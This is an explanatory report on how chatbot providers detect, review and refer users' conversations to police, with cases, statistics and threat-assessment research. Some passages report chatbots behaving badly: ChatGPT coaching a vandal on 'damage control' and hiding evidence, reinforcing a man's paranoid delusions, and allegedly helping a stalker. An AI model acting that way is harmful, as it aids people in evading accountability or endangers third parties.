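# Chatbot providers' policies on referring user conversations to law enforcement

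## What a police referral is and how the practice became public

A police referral is a chatbot company's report of a user's conversation to the police when no officer or court has asked for it. Companies such as OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) store what people write to their chatbots, and a few people write about hurting somebody. The companies use software to look for such messages, and staff read some of the messages it flags. Occasionally, a company then refers the conversation to the police.

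Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, define the practice by three features: the company acts without a request from the state, the material comes from a private conversation between a user and an AI, and the company sends it to a state authority, normally the police. They exclude cases that begin with a public post, because the user wrote it for an audience, and cases that begin with a tip from another user, because a third person did the reporting.

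A Florida case has all three features. Over about two months, Darren Zhou, then an analyst at Goldman Sachs, told ChatGPT how he meant to kill his former girlfriend, including a plan to wait outside her gym with flowers and a gun. According to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Analyst Sentenced After OpenAI Reported His ChatGPT Plans*, OpenAI judged the messages a serious threat and reported them to the FBI, and federal agents gave the records to the county sheriff. Zhou had also been sending the woman threatening messages, which she had not reported at first. Deputies checked on her, then arrested him. He pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking and two other charges and received eight years of probation.

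Under this definition, a referral can also come after the harm has happened. Prosecutors allege that Phoenix Ikner, a student at Florida State University, shot two people dead there and wounded five others in April 2025. Florida Phoenix's *Alleged FSU shooter consulted ChatGPT on when to attack* (2026) reports that, according to an OpenAI spokesperson, the company learned of the shooting later that month, found an account it believed was his and "proactively shared this information with law enforcement". This meets the three-part test for a referral, though it came too late to prevent the shooting and could only help investigators. The hard questions about referral mostly concern conversations like Zhou's, where someone at the company has to guess what a user will do next.

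### Legal requests, child-abuse reports and alerts

Chats also leave the company in other ways, which news coverage often conflates with referral. The counts below come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page.

| Route | Who starts it | Who receives the material | OpenAI's count, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal request for account details | A government agency | The agency that asked | 620 requests |
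| Legal request for the chats themselves | A government agency | The agency that asked | 146 requests |
| Emergency request | A government agency | The agency that asked | 28 requests |
| Child-abuse report | OpenAI, under a legal duty | A national clearinghouse, then the police | 126,597 reports |
| Alert | OpenAI | A parent, a chosen contact or a crisis service | No figure |
| Referral | OpenAI | The police or another state authority | No figure |

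A legal request is a subpoena, court order or warrant that the state uses to request a user's data. Under its policy for US agencies, OpenAI (2025) requires one of these before disclosing details such as a name or email address, and a warrant or its equivalent before disclosing chats. It also promises to tell the user first, unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional, for instance when a warning could put someone in danger.

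Emergency requests are the easiest of these to mistake for referrals. An officer who believes that someone may die or suffer serious injury can ask for data without a warrant, but has to explain why there is no time to get one and how the data would avert the danger. OpenAI decides case by case. For the second half of 2025, it reported ten emergency requests and released data in response to one. A referral can rest on the same legal permission, since US law lets a company disclose data in an emergency whether or not anyone has asked. But an officer who files an emergency request already has a person or an event in mind, while the suspicion behind a referral comes entirely from the company's software and staff, and the police may never have heard of the user before.

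US companies report child sexual abuse material through a separate system. They must report it once they know of it, even if no harm is imminent. The reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which reviews them and sends them on to law enforcement. OpenAI says a report may include the illegal content itself and information about the user and the child. The very large number in the table counts reports, several of which can concern one user or one image. It isn't evidence of how OpenAI judges threats of violence, because these reports are mandatory.

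An alert goes to someone who might help the user. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes one version, in which parents can link their account to their teenager's. If software and trained reviewers find possible signs of acute distress, the parents may get an email, text message or phone notification, but they don't get to read the chat. OpenAI was then preparing a similar feature that would let adults name a trusted contact. Cheon and colleagues exclude alerts from their study of referrals because, in their view, an alert mainly leads to care, while a referral can turn a conversation into an investigator's lead or a piece of evidence. Both can begin with software flagging a chat and a person reading it, but they differ in whom the company then contacts.

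### A chat that reached court without a referral

Police can also get a conversation without the company's involvement. Early on 28 August 2025, Ryan Schaefer, a 19-year-old student at Missouri State University, damaged 17 vehicles in a campus parking lot, smashing windshields and breaking mirrors. About ten minutes later he began describing it to ChatGPT and asking whether he would go to jail, and he continued for roughly an hour. Tech Times UK's *'Don't Admit Anything'* (2026) draws on the 30-page log, in which ChatGPT first told him that what he had done was serious and then turned to what it called "damage control". Among other things, it advised him to stop writing about the incident because any message could become evidence.

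The chat log from Schaefer's phone became evidence, but accounts differ on how the police got access to it. In The Independent's *Vandal charged after confessing crime to ChatGPT*, Schaefer reportedly gave investigators permission to search the phone. Tech Times UK reported that he handed over the iPhone and its password, while the radio station 97X reported that officers seized it. All three accounts may be true if they describe different moments. None of them reports that OpenAI told the police anything.

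The chat did not lead the police to him either. 97X reported that photos of the suspect had circulated on campus and that a witness had identified Schaefer, who had admitted to the witness that he smashed a windshield on his walk home. Investigators also matched his shoes to prints on several of the cars, and phone records placed him in the parking lot. He pleaded guilty to felony property damage, and the judge gave him five years of probation and 200 hours of community service.

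OpenAI would have been unlikely to refer the conversation even if its software had detected it. Schaefer was describing property damage that had already happened, and two days earlier OpenAI had said its referrals were for imminent threats of serious physical harm to people. But a cautious referral policy protects users against only one of the ways their words can reach a courtroom. *How ChatGPT conversations became 'a treasure trove' of evidence in criminal investigations* (Levenson, 2026) describes a double-murder prosecution in Florida, an arson case over the Los Angeles wildfires and a murder trial in Virginia, all of which drew on AI chat histories. A chat quoted by a prosecutor may have come from a phone, a warrant served on the company or a referral, and it is impossible to tell which from the quotation alone.

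Chats also lack the legal protection that covers conversations with a doctor or lawyer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said so in a podcast interview in July 2025. He noted that many young people use ChatGPT as a therapist, and that a court could require the company to produce what they had written. A month later, OpenAI told users that it also discloses some conversations voluntarily.

### What OpenAI disclosed in August 2025

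OpenAI disclosed the practice on 26 August 2025 in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a long post about people in mental distress. Most of the post covers how ChatGPT responds to users who may harm themselves, including the crisis lines it points them to, the tendency of its safeguards to weaken in very long conversations, and plans for parental controls and for contacting someone the user has chosen. The post mentions the police only in a three-sentence paragraph partway down a list of existing safeguards.

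OpenAI explained that when it detects users who are planning to harm others, it routes their conversations to "specialized pipelines", where a small team trained in its usage policies reviews them and can take action, such as banning an account. If the reviewers find "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", the company may refer the case to law enforcement. OpenAI added that it was not currently referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy.

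Each condition in the second sentence narrows the practice. The threat must be imminent, which excludes a vague plan for some later year. The harm must be serious, physical and to someone other than the user, so the damage to windshields in Schaefer's case would not count. Human reviewers must determine that a case meets these conditions, so software alone cannot make a referral. OpenAI wrote only that it "may" refer such a case, which does not commit it to doing so.

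OpenAI's paragraph also did not explain how reviewers tell an imminent threat from a distant one, how much of a conversation the police receive, whether the user finds out, or how often this happens. In *OpenAI Says It's Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations*, her article for the technology site Futurism, Al-Sibai complained that nobody could tell which kinds of chat would be sent to a human reader, let alone to the police. Her article drew wider attention to the paragraph, and many users were angry to learn of it.

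OpenAI had detection software, human reviewers and a threshold for calling the police in place at least two months before it described them to users in its August post. In a letter to a Canadian minister six months after the post, O’Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that OpenAI's automated system had detected an account in June 2025. Staff considered whether it broke the rules and whether it warranted a referral, she wrote, and banned it without telling the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". The account belonged to the person who later carried out the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

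Why OpenAI chose that week is less certain. It said it had planned to write more after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases", which it did not name, had persuaded it not to wait. Two cases were in the news at the time, and Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* places both in the same week. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself that spring, sued OpenAI over his death. The Wall Street Journal reported that a 56-year-old man had killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions. In an update to her article, Al-Sibai suggested that OpenAI may have been trying to preempt the second story. The timing fits, but she offered this as a guess and gave no further evidence.

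The paragraph about the police does not fit either case well. OpenAI would not have referred Raine, because his conversations concerned harm to himself. Axios describes the failing in the murder-suicide as a chatbot feeding a man's delusions, which is a problem with its replies. A referral could have helped only if the man had also written something that showed a reviewer he was about to attack someone. The post as a whole was a response to people in crisis, and the public learned of the referral policy from one part of it.

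### The five steps

Cheon and colleagues break a referral into five steps: conversation, detection, review, referral and later use. They base this division on contextual integrity, a theory developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, people share information within a setting that has its own norms about where the information may go, and a flow that violates those norms is a breach of privacy even if nothing is published. For example, a doctor can tell a nurse about a patient's disease without violating those norms, but telling the patient's employer would be a serious breach. Judging a referral therefore requires asking at each step who has the text and what they want it for.

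During a conversation, the model processes the user's words in order to answer, and normally no human sees them. At the detection stage there is still no human reader, but the company runs the same words through software that looks for danger or broken rules and may flag them. The purpose has changed from helping the user to checking on the user. This is the least visible of the changes and affects the most people, since the software has to scan a great many harmless chats to find a dangerous one.

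Review is the first stage at which a person reads what the user wrote. The reviewer decides whether to dismiss the flag, ban the account or pursue the case further, and reads more than the flagged message to do so. OpenAI's reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and at patterns in the user's behavior over time. Most cases that lead to any action end at this stage, and even when a company bans a user for violent content, it usually doesn't tell anyone else.

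In a referral, the company gives the text to the police, whose purpose is to stop someone from getting hurt. Account information can go with it, so the words may have a name attached. The last step, later use, begins when the police pass the material to prosecutors and courts. The aim is then to punish the user, sometimes for the words themselves. In September 2026, a Florida woman wrote to Claude that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages, staff reviewed them, and the company contacted the authorities. Police arrested her on a charge of making written threats. Cheon and colleagues argue that later use needs its own justification, separate from the one for the referral, because punishing someone for a sentence typed to a chatbot is a different aim from preventing an attack.

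They also point out that words someone typed to a machine in private may become an exhibit in a criminal trial, even though each step can look like a modest extension of the one before: the software already had the text, the reviewer works for the same company, and the officer sees only what the reviewer saw. Comparing every step with the original conversation, as they do, makes the overall change easier to see.

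### Two ways of being wrong

A company deciding whether to refer a user to the police can fail to report someone who then carries out an attack, or it can report someone who was only venting, writing fiction or making a bad joke, and bring police to that person's home.

The Tumbler Ridge shooting is the best-known example of a chatbot provider not alerting police. Eight people died there in February 2026, eight months after OpenAI had banned the shooter's account. DW quotes Altman's apology: "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement." OpenAI's software had flagged the account, but human reviewers judged that it did not meet the threshold for a police referral. A company can also miss an attacker because its software never flags the conversation, and a lower referral threshold would not prevent that.

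Unless a company improves its software or review, it can report fewer harmless users only by missing more dangerous ones, and vice versa. Suppose it refers a user only when the chat names a victim, a weapon and a date. Few people who are just venting will meet that test, but an attacker who doesn't mention the date won't meet it either. If the company drops the requirement for a date, it will catch more attackers but also report more people who never meant any harm. Better information can reduce both mistakes, for instance when a reviewer reads a month of conversations instead of one message. But reading more also intrudes further on the privacy of users whose flagged chats turn out to be innocent.

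Outsiders are also more likely to learn that a company failed to report a real threat than that it reported someone for nothing. After a shooting, police and journalists go through the attacker's accounts, and if a company had seen warning signs, this tends to come out. A person who was wrongly reported has good reason to keep quiet, and OpenAI's transparency page doesn't include the number of referrals, let alone mistaken ones. This difference probably pushes companies toward reporting more, since a failure to report can end in a public apology.

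Even a known case can be hard to classify. Nobody can be sure that a call to the Canadian police in June 2025 would have prevented a shooting the following February, and the Florida woman's arrest does not show whether she would have gone to the sheriff's office with a gun.

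## Finding and reviewing dangerous conversations

A company can only judge the conversations its staff see, and ChatGPT has too many users for staff to read more than a tiny share of their conversations. OpenAI described how it finds and reviews dangerous conversations on 28 April 2026, two months after its letter to the Canadian minister about the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Of the six companies that Cheon and colleagues studied, only OpenAI has published both its procedure from detection to referral and its criteria for referring someone, but its account contains almost no numbers.

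### How software flags a conversation

OpenAI's software analyzes what users write and how they behave on the service. The company listed classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching, blocklists and "other monitoring systems" among its tools.

A classifier is a program that learns from examples people have already labeled, in this case as harmful or harmless. It gives each new message a score, and the company sets the score at which a message is flagged. Setting it lower catches more dangerous messages but also flags more harmless ones. Classifiers usually take little enough computing power that companies can run them on enormous amounts of text. But they can confuse a threat with a scene from a thriller or an angry complaint about an ex-husband, because all three can use nearly the same words.

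Reasoning models are language models that work through a problem in steps before they answer. They can process a longer stretch of conversation and check, for example, whether the user has been drafting a screenplay for the past hour. This takes more time and computing power, so a company has good reason to use reasoning models on fewer conversations.

Hash matching converts a file, such as an image, into a short string of characters, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of known illegal images. This suits child-abuse images, because the same ones circulate repeatedly, but it can't recognize a plan that someone has just written. A blocklist is a list of items, such as terms or web addresses, that the software should catch whenever they appear. The classifiers and reasoning models therefore probably find most of the threats of violence that OpenAI detects. OpenAI has not explained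 how it combines the tools or what threshold it uses for flagging a conversation.

The software's results also depend on what the company is looking for. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators were focused on fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material in early 2025, and the company did not see how many disturbing conversations its chatbot was having. By June of that year, its systems also checked for violence. They flagged the future Tumbler Ridge shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit quoted in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

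### Safety summaries

A message that looks harmless on its own can seem dangerous when read with an earlier one. For example, a user might write that he wants to kill his former girlfriend and that she trains at a particular gym, then ask a week later when the gym closes. If the two messages are in separate conversations, a system that examines one conversation at a time will miss the connection.

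OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced a partial remedy called safety summaries. When a conversation contains serious warning signs, a model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note about them. If the note is relevant to something the user raises later, ChatGPT can use it to refuse a detail it would otherwise have given, try to calm the user, or suggest a safer course. The notes cover suicide, self-harm, and harm to others. OpenAI keeps them for a limited but unspecified time and does not use them to personalize ordinary chats. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a note, how much of the past to include, and how long ChatGPT should consider it.

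OpenAI presented the summaries as a way to improve the chatbot's replies. It did not mention giving them to the staff who review flagged accounts, although those reviewers can already look at a user's behavior over time. The published tests also evaluated replies, measuring how often ChatGPT responded safely in conversations OpenAI wrote to imitate high-risk situations. The table shows how much that rate improved after the update, which included new training as well as the summaries.

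| Where the warning signs appeared | Improvement, suicide and self-harm | Improvement, harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

The summaries matter mainly for the bottom row, where ChatGPT needs information from an earlier conversation. The 52% improvement is encouraging, but OpenAI didn't give the starting rate. If the improvement is relative, safe responses could have risen from 20% to about 30%, which would leave ChatGPT giving the wrong response in seven out of ten dangerous cases, or from 60% to about 91%, which would leave it doing so in about one out of ten. OpenAI also chose test cases meant to be difficult, so the results don't measure how often ChatGPT responds safely in everyday use.

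OpenAI assessed the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations, and they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error about what the user said could affect later conversations for as long as the note exists. For example, ChatGPT might treat a crime novelist as a suspect. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes.

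### What reviewers do with a flag

After the software flags an account or conversation, trained staff read it in context, looking beyond the flagged exchange because software can detect a sign of danger but miss what the person meant. OpenAI says these staff have limited access to user information, work in secure systems and must keep what they read confidential.

Reviewers have to decide whether the user broke OpenAI's rules and whether the user may commit violence. Someone who keeps asking for bomb-making instructions out of curiosity has broken the rules but may not be dangerous, while a man who politely asks how to find out when his former wife leaves work may be a threat to her without having broken any. If neither concern holds up, the reviewer can dismiss the flag or lower its priority. A reviewer who is still worried can pass the case on for closer examination.

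OpenAI reserves in-depth investigations for a small number of cases that show signs of serious real-world harm. Investigators assess the overall risk using "structured criteria", and experts in mental health and behavior help with difficult cases. If the investigators find an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police. Structured criteria are generally a fixed set of questions that every investigator must answer, which makes two investigators more likely to reach the same conclusion about the same chat and lets a supervisor check their work. But Cheon and colleagues found no document in which OpenAI sets out its criteria, so outsiders can't judge how good they are.

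Cheon and colleagues argue that every referral should require human review. Because software makes mistakes and an arrest is hard to undo, they say an identifiable person should be responsible for the decision. The argument holds only if the reviewer has enough time to disagree with the software, which depends on how many flags arrive.

People also read ChatGPT conversations for reasons unrelated to danger. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents to describe a program in which workers read users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, OpenAI hired hundreds of contractors at more than $50 an hour to rate the quality of ChatGPT's answers. They don't see usernames, but OpenAI admitted that its filters can let some personal details through. The program is separate from the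 safety checks, so a chat read by a contractor wasn't necessarily flagged as dangerous.

### Bans and appeals

When reviewers find a serious enough violation, OpenAI tries to cut off the user's access immediately. It may disable the account, ban the same person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal, and OpenAI then reviews the case again. It has not said how long an appeal takes or whether a different person handles it.

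A banned user can still carry out a plan. The Tumbler Ridge shooter opened a second account after the ban and kept talking to ChatGPT. OpenAI says it learned of that account only after the shooting, OPB reported. Cheon and colleagues point out that a banned user can also continue planning elsewhere. The company that noticed the danger then can't see how it develops, and if it hasn't told anyone, no one else is watching either.

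Reversing a ban can also be dangerous. A woman suing OpenAI says that ChatGPT helped a man stalk her. According to IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her*, the lawsuit claims that OpenAI's moderation tools had flagged his account over "mass casualty weapons". The company briefly suspended the account, then restored it after a human review. The woman later filed an abuse report. OpenAI called the situation "extremely serious and troubling" and promised to investigate but, by her account, never followed up. Police arrested the man in January 2026, and he faced four felony counts, including communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

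This is one side's account in a lawsuit, and without the chats it's impossible to tell whether the reviewer's decision was unreasonable. If the claims are accurate, the software's alarm was correct and a person overruled it. Human review, often defended as a safeguard against software that flags too much, also allows reviewers to dismiss real threats.

### What other companies say about human review

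The other five companies have published much less about this stage. Cheon and colleagues found that Meta, Google and xAI all tell users that people may read their conversations, but don't link this review to decisions about contacting the police. Meta's terms for its AI products state that review "may be automated or manual (human)". Elsewhere Meta mentions systems that detect harmful conduct and says it may contact law enforcement based on its assessment, but doesn't explain who makes that assessment.

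Anthropic and Microsoft state how convinced the company must be, with phrases such as "good-faith belief", but don't specify that a person must make that judgment. The omission doesn't prove that either company lets software contact the police without human review. In a Florida case in which Anthropic reported a woman's threats against a sheriff's office, staff reviewed the messages before the company contacted anyone. But that detail came from coverage of a single arrest, and a user could not have learned from Anthropic's policies that a person would read the messages first.

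Error rates are even harder to find. Cheon and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Christakis, who observed that the companies largely do not disclose their criteria, how many cases they handle or how often they make mistakes. Without those figures, outsiders can only assume plausible error rates and calculate the consequences.

### A screening example

Every rate in this example is assumed, and none is an estimate of how well OpenAI's system works. The number of users is an assumption too, though a realistic one: the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* cites a claim of more than 1 billion weekly users in September 2026. Suppose that in a given week:

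- ChatGPT has 1.2 billion users;
- one user in a million is really planning violence and writes something that shows it;
- the software flags 90% of these planners;
- it also flags 0.1% of everyone else;
- a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag;
- reviewers keep 80% of the real cases and mistakenly keep 0.1% of the harmless ones.

There are then 1,200 real planners, of whom the software flags 1,080 and misses 120. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the remaining users, or about 1.2 million people, so a reviewer who opens a flag at random has only about a 1 in 1,100 chance of finding a real planner.

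Reading all the flags takes about 100,000 hours a week. That is full-time work for about 2,500 people, assuming each works 40 hours a week and spends no time on meetings, training or second opinions.

The reviewers keep 864 of the 1,080 real cases and 1,200 of the harmless ones, so about 42% of the 2,064 remaining cases are real. Together, the software and the reviewers have missed 336 planners, or 28% of the total. If the company sent all the remaining cases to the police, officers would look into 1,200 harmless people every week.

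Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer more directly. The odds that a random user is a planner start at about 1 to 1,000,000. The software is 900 times as likely to flag a planner as a harmless user (90% divided by 0.1%), so a flag multiplies the odds by 900. A reviewer is 800 times as likely to keep a real case as a harmless one (80% divided by 0.1%), which multiplies the odds by another 800. The resulting odds are 720,000 to 1,000,000, a probability of 42%.

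The result also depends heavily on the assumed base rate. In the next table, only that rate changes from row to row, while the accuracy of the software and the reviewers stays the same.

| Assumed base rate | Real planners | Real cases left after review | Harmless cases left after review | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 12,000 | 8,640 | 1,200 | 88% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,200 | 864 | 1,200 | 42% |
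| 1 in 10 million | 120 | 86 | 1,200 | 7% |
| 1 in 100 million | 12 | 9 | 1,200 | 0.7% |

So the same system could be right nearly nine times out of ten or less than once in 100, depending on how many of its users are dangerous. The company would need about 2,500 reviewers in every row, because they would spend almost all their time on harmless people.

Nobody knows which row is most accurate. The middle of the table would produce over 100,000 suspicious cases a year, whereas OpenAI was referring about 15 to 30 a year in 2025, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation. Real planners may be much rarer than one in a million, or the referral threshold may exclude most of the cases that worry reviewers, but the referral count alone can't show which.

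Conversations about suicide are far more common. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users, or 1,500 in a million, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the same assumed software looked for those conversations, about 57% of its flags would be correct before human review. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's figure counts people whose words show certain signs, while the example counts people who really intend to act. It still helps explain why a method that finds suicidal users fairly well might do very badly at finding future attackers.

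A company can try to improve its software, though it can't change the base rate. Raising detection from 90% to 99% would catch more planners but increase the share of real cases after review only from 42% to 44%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would raise that share to 88% and reduce the number of reviewers needed from 2,500 to about 250.

The assumption that reviewers would wrongly keep only 0.1% of the harmless conversations they see is probably optimistic. The software has already wrongly flagged these conversations, and some will fool a person as well. If reviewers kept 1% of them, only 7% of the remaining cases would be real. Reviewers making rushed five-minute decisions might well keep more than 1%.

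### Backlogs and staffing

In its April 2026 account, OpenAI did not say how many reviewers it has or how long a flag waits before someone reads it, so estimating the effect of a small team also requires assumed numbers.

A team of 50, for example, could review 24,000 flags a week at five minutes each. To keep up with 1.2 billion users, it would need software that flagged no more than one user in 50,000 each week. At the rate in the screening example, about one in 1,000, the team could review only one flag in 50.

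A small team may still review conversations carefully. Suppose a reasoning model rereads everything that the first program flags, keeping 90% of the real cases and 1% of the harmless ones. About 13,000 of the 1.2 million weekly flags would remain, which 27 people could read, but the model would miss another 108 planners. This works only if the model makes different mistakes from the first program, and two systems trained on similar examples may well misclassify the same messages. If the second model kept 10% of the harmless cases, the company would need about 250 reviewers again.

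A backlog builds up whenever flags arrive faster than the team can read them, however large the team is. If the team of 50 can read 24,000 flags a week and 26,400 arrive each week, the unread flags will amount to more than five weeks of work after a year.

Such a delay would be especially damaging when the company wants to report imminent threats. A reviewer who opens a chat five weeks late may find that the danger has passed or that the attack has already happened. Reading the most alarming flags first would help, and OpenAI does let reviewers lower the priority of cases that seem less serious. But the flags have to be ranked before anyone reads them, so software ends up determining which threats wait. If no reviewers work at night, even the most urgent case has to wait until morning.

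OpenAI has given a target time for reviewing flagged content from teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's. Lauren Jonas, its head of youth and families, told the technology site Engadget that full-time employees review all flagged content before the company notifies parents, which it aims to do within an hour. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* repeats her statement. OpenAI's April account of how it handles threats of violence contains no comparable target.

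### An outside test of missed cases

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, has tested part of this alert system. Its test is one of the few independent measurements of how often a chatbot company misses something serious, but it covers self-harm and eating disorders, so it is only indirect evidence about threats of violence. The institute created more than a dozen new teenage accounts and linked them to parents' accounts. Testers then wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, in some cases for as long as an hour.

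The Youth AI Safety Institute reported that none of the parents' accounts received an alert. Alerts arrived only for other test accounts, which had been used to discuss sensitive topics for weeks. The institute concluded that the system seems to respond to a long history rather than to how serious a message is. If so, it would work poorly for a teenager who first mentions suicide on the night they intend to act.

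OpenAI rejected the findings. A spokesperson said in the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) that most of the testing might have taken place before the parental controls were fully active. The company said that alerts can take hours to start working after a parent links an account, and told Engadget that a technical problem might have caused further delay. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reported Common Sense Media's reply that some accounts had been linked for long enough but still produced no timely alerts.

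OpenAI's explanation could account for many of the missing alerts, but not all of them if Common Sense Media is right about the older links. The test also can't show whether the software failed to flag the conversations, a reviewer dismissed them, or an alert got stuck somewhere in between. A dozen accounts are too few to calculate a reliable error rate. The institute receives some of its money from the industry, including from the OpenAI Foundation, so it has no obvious reason to be harsh on OpenAI.

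This kind of test can't measure false positives. An outsider can pose as a teenager in danger and wait for an alert, but learning how many harmless people the system flags requires examining a sample of real flags, which only the company has. Tom Siegel, the institute's executive director, has asked OpenAI to share its data with outside researchers.

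## Deciding which threats to report

A chatbot company whose investigators review worrying conversations needs a rule for when to call the police. This referral threshold can combine up to five conditions: the harm would be severe, it is imminent, the threat is credible, the conversation points to an identifiable target, and the user has the means or has started to prepare. Each condition prevents a different kind of mistaken report but also makes the company miss a different kind of attacker.

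### What each condition excludes

A severity condition limits referrals to threats of death or serious injury. Without it, a company could report shoplifters, drug users and vandals like Ryan Schaefer. But serious violence often follows behavior that looks less serious. The U.S. Secret Service's *Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (2023) covers 173 attacks from 2016 to 2020. Of the 180 attackers, 64 (36%) had a history of bullying or harassing others, for example by following someone or making repeated unwanted calls. A user who asks a chatbot for help with that kind of harassment may never mention hurting anyone.

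Imminence matters because the police can interrupt an attack that is about to happen, whereas a threat about next year may come to nothing. But waiting until an attack is imminent can leave no time to act. The U.S. Secret Service found 13 attackers who had announced that their attack was imminent, and some of them were vague or gave only minutes' notice. One posted "I'm going in" five minutes before attacking a synagogue. In the Florida State University case, according to Mother Jones (2026), Phoenix Ikner asked ChatGPT how to take the safety off a shotgun three minutes before he allegedly started shooting. No review team could have acted on that message in time. A Finnish boy who stabbed three girls at his school in May 2025, however, had used ChatGPT to prepare for nearly four months, and for most of that time no attack was imminent.

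A threat is credible if there are signs that the person means it and could carry it out. Requiring credibility protects people who are joking, venting or writing fiction, but it relies on the reader's judgment, and even people who know the speaker often misjudge threats. *Teacher and Peer Responses to Warning Behavior in 11 School Shooting Cases* found that fellow students mostly underestimate the threats they hear, taking them for jokes or doubting that the person could act. Professionals make the same mistake. *BTAM*, Daviess's 2026 review of what happens after schools assess a threat, describes a Denver student who killed another student and himself in 2013 after a school team had rated him a low-level risk despite his significant history of threatening behavior.

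Requiring an identifiable target stops a company from reporting someone who expresses only a general hatred of people. It also means the police know whom to protect, as when deputies checked on the woman Darren Zhou had told ChatGPT he would kill. But in 118 of the 173 attacks (68%), the attacker aimed at random people, sometimes choosing them by race, religion or sex. Companies would miss fewer of these attackers if they counted a place or a group as a target instead of requiring a named person.

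Few attackers say in advance where or when they will strike. Of the 180 attackers the U.S. Secret Service studied, only 41 had threatened their target beforehand; 16 of those said where they would strike and 14 said when. A reporting threshold requiring both a place and a time would therefore have caught at most 14. The Secret Service concludes that waiting for a threat that specific can miss chances to prevent violence. It used only public sources, so some attackers may have said more than it could find.

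Evidence of means or preparation separates people who have started to act from people who only talk. But an attacker may not need to buy a weapon. In 70 of the 126 attacks with firearms, the attacker already owned at least one of the guns. Many preparations also look innocent. A Mother Jones reporter asked ChatGPT how to keep an AR-15 rifle from jamming and got a seven-point list of advice, but a sport shooter might ask the same question.

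### How often attackers talk, and how often talkers attack

The best evidence on these conditions comes from threat assessment, the practice of using what people say and do to judge whether they are likely to attack. Practitioners use "leakage" to mean telling a third party about an intention to do harm.

*Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) examined 170 people who carried out mass shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019. Seventy-nine of them (46.5%) had communicated an intent to do harm beforehand. Of these, 35 (about one in five of all the shooters) had mentioned a shooting, and the other 44 had spoken of violence in more general terms. The smaller studies reviewed in the paper found higher rates, from 58% of 115 public mass shooters to 87% of the perpetrators of the 15 deadliest shootings. Among those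 who attacked primary or secondary schools, 12 out of 13 had communicated their intent.

Of the 53 shooters who had been suicidal before the attack, 35 leaked their plans, compared with 15 of the 47 who showed no sign of being suicidal. Previous counseling was also strongly associated with leakage. Peterson and colleagues found no such link with most signs of fame-seeking, and they interpret leakage as a cry for help. If they are right, the criminal charges that can follow a referral to the police could make the crisis worse.

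All these figures describe people who had already killed. A company needs to know how likely a user is to attack after writing something alarming, which is a very different number. Schools have the most data on this, because many have teams that assess threats and record what happens next. Kerere, Cornell and colleagues (2025), in *Student attacks following a school threat assessment*, studied 14,126 cases from 1,692 Florida schools. An attack followed in 1,533 cases (10.9%), and serious injury followed in 38, roughly one case in 370.

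Most of these "attacks" would fall far below any chatbot company's reporting threshold. In a five-state study that Daviess summarizes, students attempted violence in 234 cases, of which seven caused serious injury and over 100 caused none. The University of Virginia reported that students tried to carry out 62 of 1,865 threats (3.3%), and that some attempts led to fights but none caused serious injury. In smaller studies, the share of threats that students attempted ranges from 2.5% to 17%.

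Schools that follow the model developed by the psychologist Dewey Cornell sort threats into transient ones, which aren't serious, and substantive ones, which call for protective action. *School Threat Assessment* (Cornell, 2022) arranges threats on a scale that runs from figures of speech, jokes and fleeting anger, through boasting and attempts to frighten someone, to warnings of impending violence. A team gathers information, including a detailed account of the threat, before classifying it. When 35 Virginia schools first tried the method on 188 threats, they resolved 70% as transient, according to the University of Virginia's *VA Student Threat Assessment Guidelines Research*.

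The sorting works fairly well. The table gives the range across two large studies that Daviess reviews.

| How the school team rated the threat | Share of cases in which the student then attempted an attack |
|---|---|
| Very serious | 29–30% |
| Serious | 22–33% |
| Transient | 7–8% |

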